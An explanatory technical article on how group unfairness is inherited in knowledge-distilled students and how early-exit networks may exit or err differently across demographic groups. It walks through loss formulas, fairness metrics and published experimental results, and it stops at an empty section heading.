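# Bias in distilled and early-exit models: how it is inherited, and whether exit decisions follow protected attributes

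## What do distillation and early exit do, and how is unfairness between groups measured?

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer below, and the last one scores every possible answer. Large networks tend to be accurate but need a lot of computation, because every input passes through every layer. Engineers who want to run a network on a phone, or to serve many users from a few machines, try to reduce this computation without losing much accuracy. Two common methods are knowledge distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher), and early exit, which keeps the large network but stops the computation before the last layer for some inputs.

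Developers usually judge both methods by average accuracy, which can stay the same while results get worse for people of one race, sex or dialect. Protected attributes are characteristics like these, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Researchers have begun to check whether distilled and early-exit networks work equally well for the groups these attributes define.

### How a student is trained

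In ordinary training, each example comes with one correct label. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, added soft targets, which are the probabilities that the teacher model gives to all the answers, right and wrong. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. The ratios among the wrong answers show which things the teacher treats as similar, which a single label can't show.

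The student's training then minimizes a weighted sum of two terms:

(1 − α)·CE(label, student) + α·KL(teacher, student)

CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the teacher's whole distribution with the student's. For each answer, it multiplies the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's, then adds up the results. The sum is zero only when the two distributions match. The weight α runs from 0, which uses only the labels, to 1, which uses only the teacher. Hinton and colleagues wrote the teacher term as a cross-entropy instead. The two versions differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change, so both train the student in the same direction. Hinton and colleagues generally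 got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the teacher term.

Temperature controls how much of the teacher's ranking of wrong answers reaches the student. A network turns its raw scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, and the temperature T divides the scores first:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Three answers with scores of 4, 2 and 0 get probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at T = 1, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at T = 2. The order stays the same, but at the higher temperature the wrong answers have enough probability to affect training. The teacher and student use the same raised temperature in the KL term, while the label term stays at T = 1, as does the student once it is in use. Raising the temperature scales the gradients of the KL term by about 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiplied that term by T² to keep it in balance with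 the label term. When they cut the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, later tested whether the temperature also affects fairness.

In one of the 2015 experiments, a teacher made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 when trained without a teacher and 74 when trained with soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training set. The student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly after they raised its bias term for that digit. They chose the size of this increase using the test set, so the figure is somewhat inflated. Even so, the student had learned to recognize 3s using only the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

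### How a multi-exit network stops early

An exit is a small classifier that engineers attach to an intermediate layer. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) described the procedure that most later systems follow. The input goes through the first block of layers. The first exit turns that block's output into probabilities, and the exit rule compares a measure of confidence with a threshold. If confidence is high enough, the network returns the exit's top answer and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, the first block's output goes through the second block, and the next exit applies the same test. The last layer gives an answer for any input that reaches it, regardless of confidence.

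In their version of AlexNet, an image classifier, 65.6% of test images left at the first exit, 25.2% left at the second, and 9.2% went through the whole network. The average time per image on a graphics processor fell from 3.15 to 1.30 milliseconds, and accuracy rose slightly. ResNet-110, a much deeper network, gained less. There, 44.7% of images needed every layer, and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points.

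Early exit is more complicated in language models because they produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and can make a separate exit decision for each. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, attached a trained exit halfway up several small models and accepted its token whenever the top probability passed a threshold. At every layer, a model uses the internal state of earlier tokens to compute later ones, so when a token exits early, the system has to fill in the values for the layers it skipped.

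Researchers disagree about how many layers current language models can skip through early exit. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an exit rule that used how closely each layer already matched the final one, information that is unavailable in practice. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the rule could skip 4.69% of layers in Llama 2 and 0.18% in Llama 3 with little loss of accuracy, though it could skip 7.26% in OpenAI's newer open model. However, the study read the intermediate layers with the model's own output layer. Kaplan found that this kind of direct reading gave acceptable results for about 1% of tokens at best, compared with 61 to 78% after fitting a small adapter. The low figures therefore apply more to unmodified models than to models with trained exits.

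### Kinds of exit rule

The most common exit rule uses confidence, stopping at the first exit whose highest predicted probability passes a threshold. BranchyNet instead stops when entropy falls below a threshold. *DistrEE* (2025), a system for running early-exit networks across several devices, defines entropy as −Σ p log p over the answers. Entropy is low when one answer dominates. With two answers, it is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 for 99% against 1%. The choice between confidence and entropy seems to matter little. In Kaplan's tests, top probability, entropy and the margin between the two best answers came within about two percentage points of one another.

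Both versions rely on a single classifier, which can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a rule based on agreement between exits, regardless of the size of the probabilities. A counter goes up by one each time an exit gives the same answer as the exit before it, and returns to zero when the answer changes. The network stops when the counter reaches a preset number. With that number set to six, a 12-layer language model ran 1.57 times as fast, and its average score over eight tasks rose from 84.4 to 85.1.

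A learned gate replaces the hand-set threshold with a small trained component. Regol, Chataoui and Coates (2023), in *Jointly-Learned Exit and Inference for a Dynamic Neural Network*, trained gates and exits together to minimize prediction error plus a penalty for computation. Their gates use top probability, entropy and margin as inputs, so the exit decision is still based on confidence. *Adaptive Inference through Early-Exit Networks* (Laskaridis, Kouris and Lane, 2021) describes other learned gates that work directly from the network's internal features.

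Finally, a designer can fix the depth in advance. Laskaridis and colleagues describe cutting the network at one exit and installing only the lower part on a given device. Balcony, a system for language models that Shen and Zou discuss in *River-LLM* (2026), offers modes that stop at three quarters, half or a quarter of the depth. These exit rules are input-independent, meaning that the input doesn't affect where the computation stops. They usually reduce accuracy somewhat. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the first layers of their model, the average score fell from 84.4 to 80.0 with six layers and 81.9 with nine.

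HashEE, one of the methods covered in *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025), never computes a confidence score. It assigns exit layers by frequency or by clusters of similar inputs, so the words a person uses can still determine how much processing their input gets.

### Where the two techniques meet

Exits near the bottom of a network are weak classifiers, and distillation is a standard way to improve them. Laskaridis and colleagues give the usual loss as the exit's error on the labels plus α times the KL divergence from a later exit, often the last. This is the same loss used to train a student, except that the teacher and student are parts of one network. Some systems train the exits on a single user's data, using the last exit's predictions as labels.

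Exits can also be added to a distilled student. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?*, attached exits to the language model BERT and to DistilBERT, its distilled six-layer version. On all three classification tasks, DistilBERT's confidence matched its actual accuracy less well. On movie-review sentiment, the calibration error, which measures this mismatch, was 4.8% for DistilBERT and 3.2% for BERT. This is one pair of models, but the finding matters for any exit rule based on confidence. Whichever method is applied first, the aim is usually to run the model on a phone, a laptop or another machine with little memory and power.

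### Measuring unfairness between groups

None of these exit rules needs a person's race or sex as an input, but they can still treat groups differently because other features often predict the protected attribute, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The only way to find out whether they do is to compare results by group.

Suppose a network screens loan applications from two groups of 100 people, and half of each group would in fact repay.

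| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 45 | 35 |
| Would repay, refused | 5 | 15 |
| Would not repay, approved | 5 | 15 |
| Would not repay, refused | 45 | 35 |

*Demographic parity* means that both groups receive the favorable answer equally often. Here the network approves 50 people in each group, so the demographic parity difference is zero, yet a reliable applicant from group B is three times as likely to be refused as one from group A. Hardt and colleagues objected to the measure for this reason and because a perfect system can fail it. If 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay, a network that approved exactly those people would show a difference of 0.20.

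*Equalized odds* compares people whose true outcome is the same. In the table, the true positive rate, the share of good borrowers whom the network approves, is 90% in group A and 70% in group B. The false positive rate, the share of bad borrowers whom it approves, is 10% in group A and 30% in group B. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps in absolute value, which is 0.20 here because both gaps are that size. Zero means that both rates are the same across the groups. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou use this definition, as does Fairlearn, a widely used software library. *Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Facial Attribute Classification* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2023) instead adds the two gaps before taking the absolute value, so the table's gaps of +20 and −20 points give zero. Equalized odds scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define the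 measure the same way.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group for which the model is least accurate. If a network is right for 90 of 100 people in group A and 70 of 100 in group B, its worst-group accuracy is 70%, although its overall accuracy is 80%. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made worst-group accuracy a training goal and raised it by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

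### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

With early exit, groups can differ in how many layers process their inputs as well as in the answers they get. The exit-rate gap is the difference between two groups in the share of inputs that stop at a given exit. The error gap is the difference in their error rates, at one exit or for the whole system. The computation gap is the difference in the processing or waiting time their inputs require.

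Any of them can be zero while another is not:

- If half of each group stops at the first exit, but that exit is right for 95% of group A's inputs and 80% of group B's, there is an error gap at that exit and no exit-rate gap.
- If 80% of group A and 40% of group B stop at the first exit, and every exit errs on one input in ten for both groups, there is an exit-rate gap and no error gap.
- If all of group A stops at the middle one of three evenly spaced exits, while group B splits equally between the first and the last, the average computation is the same and the exit rates are not.

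Kaplan's measurements show two of these quantities pulling against each other. He gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model the same sixty topics in English and in Chinese. With one strict threshold for all traffic, 9.1% of English tokens and 7.6% of Chinese tokens left early. He then set a separate threshold for each language, so that in both cases 90% of the early tokens were ones the full model rated as likely. The Chinese rate stayed at 7.6% and the English rate rose to 21.8%. Holding both languages to the same standard of agreement widened the exit-rate gap from 1.5 to 14.2 points. (No native speaker had reviewed the Chinese prompts, so the translation may account for part of it.)

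An early-exit model can often agree with the full model and still give wrong answers. On arithmetic problems, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 60 out of 60 correctly at full depth but only 12 out of 60 with early exit, although 87% of its early tokens counted as acceptable. An audit that compares groups only on agreement could therefore miss a large gap in their error rates.

Exit rates are an equally poor guide to time. In *TIDE* (2026), a system that adds learned exits to finished language models, at least 99% of tokens exited early, but throughput rose by 8.1% at most. The confidence test itself takes time, and in Kaplan's 1.5-billion-parameter model it needs about as much computation as five of the 28 layers. Teerapittayanon and colleagues noted that when a processor handles inputs in batches, the whole batch must finish before the next one starts, so an input that exits early may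 wait for the slowest input in its batch. Regol and colleagues had to assume inputs of a fixed size to treat computation as depending only on the exit. If one group's messages are twice as long as another's, that group needs more computation even when the same share of tokens exits at every layer.

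## How does a teacher's bias reach its student?

A distilled student can become less accurate for one group than for another in three ways. It can copy the teacher's mistakes about that group through the soft targets. It can learn from the same biased data as the teacher, which would probably make it biased even without a teacher. Or it can be too small to learn everything the teacher learned, and so rely on simple features that work for most people but fail for a minority. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, giving the teacher less weight in training helps against copied mistakes but does not correct biased labels.

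### How soft targets pass on a mistake

At temperature 1, a short calculation shows which student minimizes the distillation loss, where α is the weight on the teacher and 1 − α the weight on the label. Write y_k, t_k and s_k for the probabilities that the label, the teacher and the student give to answer k. The label gives 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the others. Without the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student can't change, the loss is

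−Σ_k [(1 − α)·y_k + α·t_k]·log s_k

This is the cross-entropy between the student and a mixture of the label and the teacher. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, so the student's ideal target for each answer is

(1 − α)·label + α·teacher probability

In the loan-screening example, suppose a member of group B would repay, so the true label is 1, but the teacher gives that label a probability of only 0.3. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, and the student learns to approve the loan. With α = 0.9, the target is 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37, and the student learns to refuse it despite the correct label. The target, 1 − 0.7α, falls below 0.5 when α exceeds about 0.71. If the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to an equally reliable member of group A, whose label is also 1, that applicant's target at α = 0.9 is 0.91.

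With any number of answers, if the teacher gives its top wrong answer a probability m higher than the correct one, the wrong answer outranks the correct one in the target once α exceeds 1/(1 + m). In the example, m is 0.4, so the threshold is about 0.71. The threshold rises to 0.91 for a lead of 0.1 and falls to just above 0.5 when the teacher is nearly certain of its mistake. Below 0.5, a correct label always wins. The low label weights that worked best for Hinton and colleagues put α in the range where a teacher's confident mistakes can outweigh correct labels.

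Real labels are also noisier than in this example, and a student tends to give similar people similar answers. If only 80% of the people who resemble this applicant repay, their average target is 0.8·(1 − α) + 0.3α, and the switch comes earlier, at α = 0.6.

The effect of temperature depends on whether it is applied to the teacher alone or to both models. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) applied it only to the teacher, so the formula still holds with the teacher's flattened probabilities. At T = 2, the teacher's 0.3 becomes 0.40, and the switch moves from 0.71 to 0.83. Hinton and colleagues flattened both models' probabilities. A student that reproduces the teacher's original scores then still minimizes the KL term, so it's less obvious that a higher temperature protects anyone. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou did find, however, that a higher temperature made students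 treat similar inputs more alike.

*PCoreSet* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves the mixture formula as a theorem and derives a corollary called "Student Bias Inheritance". The paper trains small image classifiers from large vision-language models, and "bias" there means that the teacher's predictions cluster in a few regions instead of using the whole range of possible probabilities. Suppose there are K clusters, each with a center μ and a radius r. If the student comes within ε of its ideal target on every input, each of its predictions lies within αr + ε of the point (1 − α)·label + αμ. With C possible labels, the student therefore has at most K·C clusters. The labels shift the teacher's clusters and α shrinks them, but the student's predictions still depend on them. In the loan example, if the teacher's predictions for reliable members of group B cluster around 0.3, the student's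 cluster around 0.65 or 0.37, depending on α.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the student stays close to the ideal target on new inputs. That target includes the true label, so the student can only stay close to it if it can already predict the labels of those inputs. The corollary also does not cover demographic groups, and K·C is only an upper limit. Kang and colleagues checked the prediction on real models. With one labeled image per class, a distilled student's outputs were closer to the calculated centers than those of a student trained on labels alone. They regard the inherited structure as mostly useful. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, distillation raised accuracy from 33.4% to 60.7% when there were few labeled images, chosen at random.

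### Mistakes on inputs outside the student's training data

A large teacher often fits all its training labels, so the soft targets may contain no wrong answers for a student trained on the same examples to copy. The student can still pick up the teacher's mistakes on new inputs. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, explained why with a linear classifier. Many sets of weights can classify the labeled examples correctly, but only the teacher's own weights reproduce its exact scores on m + 1 examples in general position, where m is the number of features. A student that matches those scores therefore makes the same decision as the teacher on every input, including those the teacher gets wrong.

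Neural networks follow this pattern only roughly. In one test, the teacher learned from gray digits, colored digits and digits pasted onto photographs, while the students trained only on gray digits. Distillation still gave the student an ability that its own training images could not have taught it. On colored digits, it raised the student's accuracy from 72.9% to 91.8% and the overlap between the student's and the teacher's decisions from 0.42 to 0.67.

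The same researchers then tested whether a harmful property passes from teacher to student in this way. The task was to classify gender from photographs of faces in FairFace, a dataset that covers seven racial groups. The teacher trained on 24,000 images, with 4,000 from each of six groups and none from the seventh, which the study calls Race 3. The student trained on 3,850 images, with 2,000 from Race 3 and between 0 and 800 from each of the other groups. The researchers chose this mix so that a model trained on it would do about equally well on every group.

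When trained alone, the student was roughly fair across races. The teacher was more accurate overall but did relatively poorly on Race 3. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but its accuracy rose less for Race 3 than for the other groups, which opened a gap between them.

This design rules out the student's size and training data as explanations. Both models were 20-layer networks of the same type, so the student was not too small to do what the teacher did. They trained on different selections of images, and the student's own selection produced a fair model. The teacher is therefore the likely source of the bias. However, Race 3 made up over half of the student's data, so any teacher, even a fair one, might have helped that group less. A second teacher trained on all seven groups would help to separate these explanations.

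### Why rare and difficult groups can lose

The harm can also appear when no one has deliberately made the teacher biased. Lukasik and colleagues compared distilled students with identical networks trained on labels alone, to isolate the teacher's effect. They first treated each class of image as a group. Distilling one 34-layer network into another on ImageNet raised average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points.

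Scarce data seems to be part of the cause. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, distillation improved accuracy both on average and on the worst classes. After researchers removed images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest, distillation still raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4%, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 2.3% to 0.9%. Rarity alone doesn't explain the drop, because a class with few examples can still be easy to learn. In a similarly unbalanced dataset with only ten classes, distillation improved even the worst class.

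To find the cause, Lukasik and colleagues sorted the 100 classes by the teacher's accuracy and divided them into ten equal sets. They then measured the teacher's margin on test images, which is its probability for the correct answer minus its highest probability for a wrong one. The average margin was negative in five of the ten sets. In those sets the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher, so it amplified the teacher's mistakes as well as copying them. The student's probability for the correct answer also tended to fall in all ten sets, including those where its accuracy improved.

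Repeating distillation, with each student becoming the teacher of the next, reduced accuracy on the ten worst classes from 3.0% without distillation to 0.9% after one round and zero after two. Average accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

The mixture formula explains only some of these losses. The CIFAR-100 students learned from the teacher's probabilities alone, so no labels could correct them. On ImageNet, α was only 0.2, and at that value a correct label always has the highest probability in the target. The ImageNet students must have lost accuracy less directly, perhaps because the soft targets gave them a weaker training signal toward the correct answer in classes that were already difficult. The 2022 journal version of *Teacher's Pet* adds a formal result on how distillation can harm underrepresented groups in certain regression settings.

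#### Results by race and sex

The same study tested protected attributes, using census records of about 48,000 people. The task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. The teacher combined 500 decision trees, the student was a single tree, and α was 0.9. Distillation raised the student's balanced accuracy, which weights high and low earners equally as groups, from 76.2% to 79.3%.

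| Group | Change for high earners (points) | Change for low earners (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | +7.8 | −2.2 |
| White women | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Black men | +9.5 | −1.6 |
| Black women | −2.4 | −0.1 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men | +19.6 | −5.9 |

For the last group, the distilled student predicted a high income more often, which raised these men's true positive rate by 19.6 points and their false positive rate by 5.9 points. The paper's main text presents them as clearly worse off, citing a 5.9-point drop in accuracy, but that figure covers only the low earners. Whether the change hurts these men depends on how the prediction is used. For Black women, the student became slightly less accurate at both income levels.

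Some of the numbers may also depend on only one or two people. The fall of 2.4 points for high-earning Black women could come from one person in 42, and the largest fall in the study, 66.7 points for high-earning Native American women, could come from two people in three. The census experiment shows that the benefits of distillation can be very uneven across groups, but it's weak evidence about how much any small group loses. The researchers also didn't check whether these changes came from the teacher's mistakes, although they had traced the changes in the image classes to them.

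#### Trusting the teacher only where it is reliable

If unreliable teaching causes the harm, the student should learn more from the labels wherever the teacher does badly. Lukasik and colleagues therefore gave each class its own α. For each held-out example of a class, their method, AdaAlpha, subtracts the teacher's average probability for the wrong answers from its probability for the correct one. The α for that class is the mean of these differences, or zero if the mean is negative. In a task with two answers, a teacher that averages 0.9 on the correct answer gets an α of 0.8, and one that averages 0.3 gets an α of zero and has no influence.

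On the unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, AdaAlpha raised average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%. It raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 0.9% to 4.2%, compared with 2.3% for the student trained without a teacher. On ImageNet, it recovered most of the accuracy lost on the ten worst classes. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, accuracy on the 100 worst classes was about 1% with or without AdaAlpha.

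A further test on the ordinary CIFAR-100 supports the explanation. When the researchers shuffled the α values among classes, accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 56.6% to 53.1%. The benefit therefore depended on reducing the teacher's influence for the right classes.

However, AdaAlpha sets its weights by class, so it can miss a badly served group within a class. Suppose 90% of the reliable borrowers belong to group A and get 0.9 from the teacher, while the other 10% belong to group B and get 0.3. The average difference is 0.68, so α is 0.68 for both groups. The target for group B is then 0.52, barely above the 0.5 threshold. Separate weights for each group would set group B's α to zero, but they would require labeled examples from each group and a record of each borrower's group. Lukasik and colleagues did not try their remedy on the census groups. *Robust distillation for worst-class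 performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) later examined the related question of whether to build protection for the worst classes into the teacher's training, the student's or both.

### Fitting the teacher to the student's errors

AdaAlpha reduces the influence of a biased teacher. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proposes a way to keep using one while correcting for its bias. In this setting, the teacher learns from labeled source data, and the student must make predictions for a separate set of unlabeled target inputs. The two sets can differ, for instance if the labeled examples come mostly from one group and the target inputs mostly from another.

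The usual approach, called soft matching, fits the teacher to the labels and then trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on the target inputs. This is distillation with α = 1. If the teacher systematically distorts what it learns, the student has only the distorted predictions to learn from, and more data won't help.

Residual-as-Teacher uses the teacher differently, in a loop:

1. The student makes predictions for the labeled source data, and the algorithm records its errors.
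2. The teacher learns to predict those errors from the inputs.
3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on the unlabeled target inputs.
4. The student subtracts a fraction of the estimated errors from its predictions and refits itself to the result.

The loop repeats until the student stops changing.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose the correct value is 1, and the teacher always returns half the true value of whatever it estimates. With soft matching, the student ends up at 0.5. With Residual-as-Teacher, a student that starts at 0 is too low by 1. The teacher estimates this shortfall as 0.5, so the student moves to 0.5. The teacher then estimates the remaining shortfall of 0.5 as 0.25, so the student moves to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on toward 1. The teacher is still as biased, but its bias applies to an error that shrinks with each step.

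The proof covers a more general version of this case. Both models use kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from similarity to known examples and adds a penalty that keeps the fitted function smooth. The teacher's penalty is too strong and stays fixed however much data arrives, while the student's is free to vary. The true function has to be one that the student could represent, and there must be enough labeled examples relative to the teacher's penalty. Under these conditions, Yamamoto and Wainwright constructed a class of problems in which the worst-case squared error of soft matching never falls below a fixed positive level, whatever penalty the student uses. For Residual-as-Teacher, the error is at most a constant times

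R²·(σ²/(nR²))^(2b/(2a + 1))

n is the number of labeled examples, σ² is the noise in the labels, and R limits the size of the true function. The exponents a and b describe how quickly the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix shrink for the source and target inputs. If both are 1, eight times as much data cuts this bound to a quarter. No method that uses the same data can improve on this rate. A separate theorem shows that the loop converges if the teacher's error estimates are similar enough to a true gradient, which ordinary training follows.

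The researchers also tried both methods on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The target images were blurred or pixelated, and the teachers were small, deliberately crude networks with as few as four units in their first layer. With little corruption, soft matching had a slightly lower loss. As the corruption increased, Residual-as-Teacher had the lower loss, and for blurred images its advantage was much larger with the cruder teacher. The correction therefore seems most worthwhile when the teacher is badly biased and the new inputs differ a lot from the labeled ones.

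None of these experiments measured differences between demographic groups, and the method can't correct an error that the teacher can't detect. If the student's predictions are too high for group A and equally too low for group B, a teacher that can't distinguish the groups may estimate an average error of zero, and the loop stops without correcting the gap. The method also requires retraining the teacher in every round, which is impractical if the teacher is very large or the developer can use it only through a company's service.

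### When the data or the student's size is responsible

Biased labels affect a student differently from mistakes that only its teacher makes. Suppose lenders recorded 40% of the reliable borrowers in group B as bad risks. A teacher that fits these records well gives such people a probability of about 0.6 of being good risks. The labels also average 0.6, so the student's average target is about 0.6 whatever the value of α. Lowering α would help if only the teacher had made the mistake, but here the labels contain it too. A student of the same size trained without a teacher would also show the bias, so comparing the two students is a useful check on whether the teacher introduced it.

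Data can also mislead both models even when every label is correct. In the bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label without being a reason for it. A model that relies only on the background does well on average but fails on water birds photographed on land.

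The student's limited capacity can make this worse, even if the teacher recognizes the birds themselves. Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 photographs. A student too small to learn the shapes of birds can still get 95% of the answers right from the background, but all 50 of its errors are on the photographs where the background doesn't match. The teacher's soft targets for those 50 are correct, but the student can't fit them without giving up a rule that works for the other 950.

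*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* tested whether students keep the benefits of debiasing, which is training that reduces a model's reliance on spurious features. The benefits transferred well when teacher and student had similar numbers of parameters. In some cases distillation increased the student's reliance on spurious features, and using a larger teacher did not reduce this effect. Both findings suggest that the student's size may limit how much of the benefit it keeps. Overall robustness sometimes stayed stable while results for particular types of bias changed a lot, so a single summary score could miss these changes.

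The ImageNet results from Lukasik and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the effects of a weak teacher and a small student. The table shows how distillation changed accuracy, in percentage points, on the ten worst classes.

| | 50-layer student | 34-layer student | 18-layer student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-layer teacher | −0.43 | −2.05 | −1.00 |
| 34-layer teacher | not tested | −2.60 | −3.60 |
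| 18-layer teacher | not tested | not tested | −3.80 |

For the 18-layer student, the loss grows from 1.0 to 3.8 points as the teacher gets smaller, which suggests that the teacher's weaknesses matter. With the 50-layer teacher, both smaller students lose more than the 50-layer student, as the capacity explanation predicts, but the smallest loses less than the middle one. Lukasik and colleagues saw no clear link between the loss and the size gap between teacher and student. Each figure covers only ten of the 1,000 classes, so differences of about a point may be noise.

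## Are distilled classifiers and encoders more biased than their teachers?

Distilled students often have larger gaps between groups than their teachers. This alone doesn't show that distillation caused the difference, because a small model trained without a teacher may have even larger gaps. Studies that include such a model disagree about whether distillation reduces or increases bias, partly because they measure different kinds.

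### Choosing the comparison model

To separate the effect of distillation from that of size, researchers can use the same check as Lukasik and colleagues: an undistilled model, which has the student's architecture but learns only from the labels. For any fairness gap G,

G(student) − G(teacher) = [G(undistilled) − G(teacher)] + [G(student) − G(undistilled)]

The first bracket is the effect of using a smaller model, and the second is the effect of distillation.

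Mohammadshahi and Ioannou measured all three models. In one test, the models judged whether people in photographs were smiling. The equalized odds difference between younger and older people was 4.69 percentage points for the teacher, 6.11 for the small model trained without distillation, and 4.98 for a student distilled at a temperature of 10. The smaller size added 1.42 points and distillation removed 1.13, so the student's gap was 0.29 points larger than its teacher's.

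A company that has audited its teacher needs to know whether the student would pass the same audit, which depends on the total difference. An engineer who needs a small model anyway is deciding whether to train it with a teacher, which depends only on the second bracket.

### Changes in individual classes

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou began with five image datasets with no protected attributes and classes of about equal size. They treated each class as a group. They trained five teachers and five students from different random initializations for each combination of networks and temperature. The weight on the teacher, α, was 0.8.

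They divided each class's accuracy by the model's overall accuracy, so that an equal proportional improvement in every class would leave the ratios unchanged. A class counted as affected if its ratio differed between two sets of models with a p-value of 0.05 or less. The table shows how many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes were affected. One student was an 18-layer convolutional network, and the other was a small vision transformer.

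| Temperature | 18-layer student vs. undistilled | 18-layer student vs. teacher | Transformer student vs. undistilled | Transformer student vs. teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 | 83 | 397 |
| 5 | 190 | 218 | 215 | 206 |
| 10 | 408 | 86 | 426 | 78 |
| 40 | 223 | 238 | 276 | 244 |

The paper's headline figure, that distillation significantly affects up to 41% of classes, matches the 408 classes for the 18-layer student. About 50 classes in 1,000 would pass the test by chance, so the counts near 80 are only slightly above that level, while those near 400 are far above it. On the two ten-class datasets, the count never exceeded one.

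These counts show that raising the temperature, up to 10, made the student's strengths and weaknesses more like the teacher's and less like those of an undistilled model. They don't measure harm, because an affected class may have gained or lost accuracy. The 18-layer student's overall accuracy rose from 68.6% without a teacher to 70.8% at a temperature of 10.

### Fairness as the temperature rises

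The same researchers then used three datasets with groups they could compare:

- CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The networks detected smiles or eyeglasses, and the groups were younger and older people. A further test of smiles compared men and women.
- Trifeature contains artificial images of ten shapes in ten colors and ten textures. The networks identified the shape, while color and texture stood in for protected attributes.
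- HateXplain contains social media posts, which the models classified as toxic or not. The groups were posts that refer to race (or gender) and posts that don't, so this test compares topics rather than authors.

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The students' figures are for a temperature of 10 on images and 9 on posts.

| Task and groups | Equalized odds: teacher | Undistilled | Student | Demographic parity: teacher | Undistilled | Student |
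|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, by age | 4.69 | 6.11 | 4.98 | 9.41 | 10.60 | 8.86 |
| Eyeglasses, by age | 1.18 | 1.76 | 1.42 | 2.14 | 3.21 | 2.05 |
| Shapes, by color | 0.00 | 2.81 | 1.01 | 3.64 | 4.12 | 3.10 |
| Shapes, by texture | 1.07 | 2.98 | 1.77 | 3.76 | 4.61 | 3.37 |
| Toxic posts, by gender topic | 1.63 | 4.79 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 2.87 | 0.76 |
| Toxic posts, by race topic | 1.13 | 6.41 | 2.99 | 1.64 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

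Every student in the table had smaller gaps than the undistilled model, and the gaps shrank fairly steadily as temperature rose. For smiles, the equalized odds difference was 6.02 at a temperature of 1, 5.36 at 4 and 4.98 at 10. The standard deviation across the five runs was at most 0.11, so random variation is unlikely to explain the trend. Accuracy stayed between 92.1% and 93.2%.

A likely reason is that the teachers were fairer than the undistilled models in all six tests, and a higher temperature brought the students closer to their teachers. With two possible answers and a difference of d between their scores, the teacher's probability for the higher-scoring answer is

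1/(1 + exp(−d/T)) ≈ 1/2 + d/(4T) when T is large

Suppose d is 6 for a broad smile and 2 for a faint one. At T = 1, the teacher's probabilities are 99.8% and 88.1%, so both targets are close to a plain label of "smiling". At T = 10, they are 64.6% and 55.0%. The first is about three times as far from 50% as the second, just as 6 is three times 2. The student therefore learns how strongly the teacher scores each face as well as which answer it gives. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou suggest instead that the teacher's knowledge makes the student give more weight to demographic attributes, but they did not test this.

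If the first explanation is right, the benefit requires a fair teacher. A higher temperature would also bring a student closer to an unfair teacher, as in the experiment by Ojha and colleagues, where the teacher was trained without examples from one racial group. None of the six tests included a teacher less fair than the undistilled model.

#### Students that appear fairer than their teachers

All six students had a smaller demographic parity difference than their teachers. Only one, on posts about gender, also had a smaller equalized odds difference.

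The shape test shows why the demographic parity result can mislead. With colors as the groups, the teacher classified every test image correctly but still had a demographic parity difference of 3.64 points, because some shapes are more common in some colors in the test images. Hardt and colleagues pointed out that even a perfect system can show such a difference. The student misclassified 7.2% of the images and had a smaller difference, 3.10 points. It was not fairer in any useful sense, because its errors hid part of a real difference between the colors.

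The result for posts about gender is better evidence. The student's equalized odds difference was 1.28 points (SD 0.08), compared with 1.63 (SD 0.05) for the teacher. The student was about two points less accurate. But even at high temperatures, students never treated similar inputs as consistently as their teachers did.

#### Where the benefit stops

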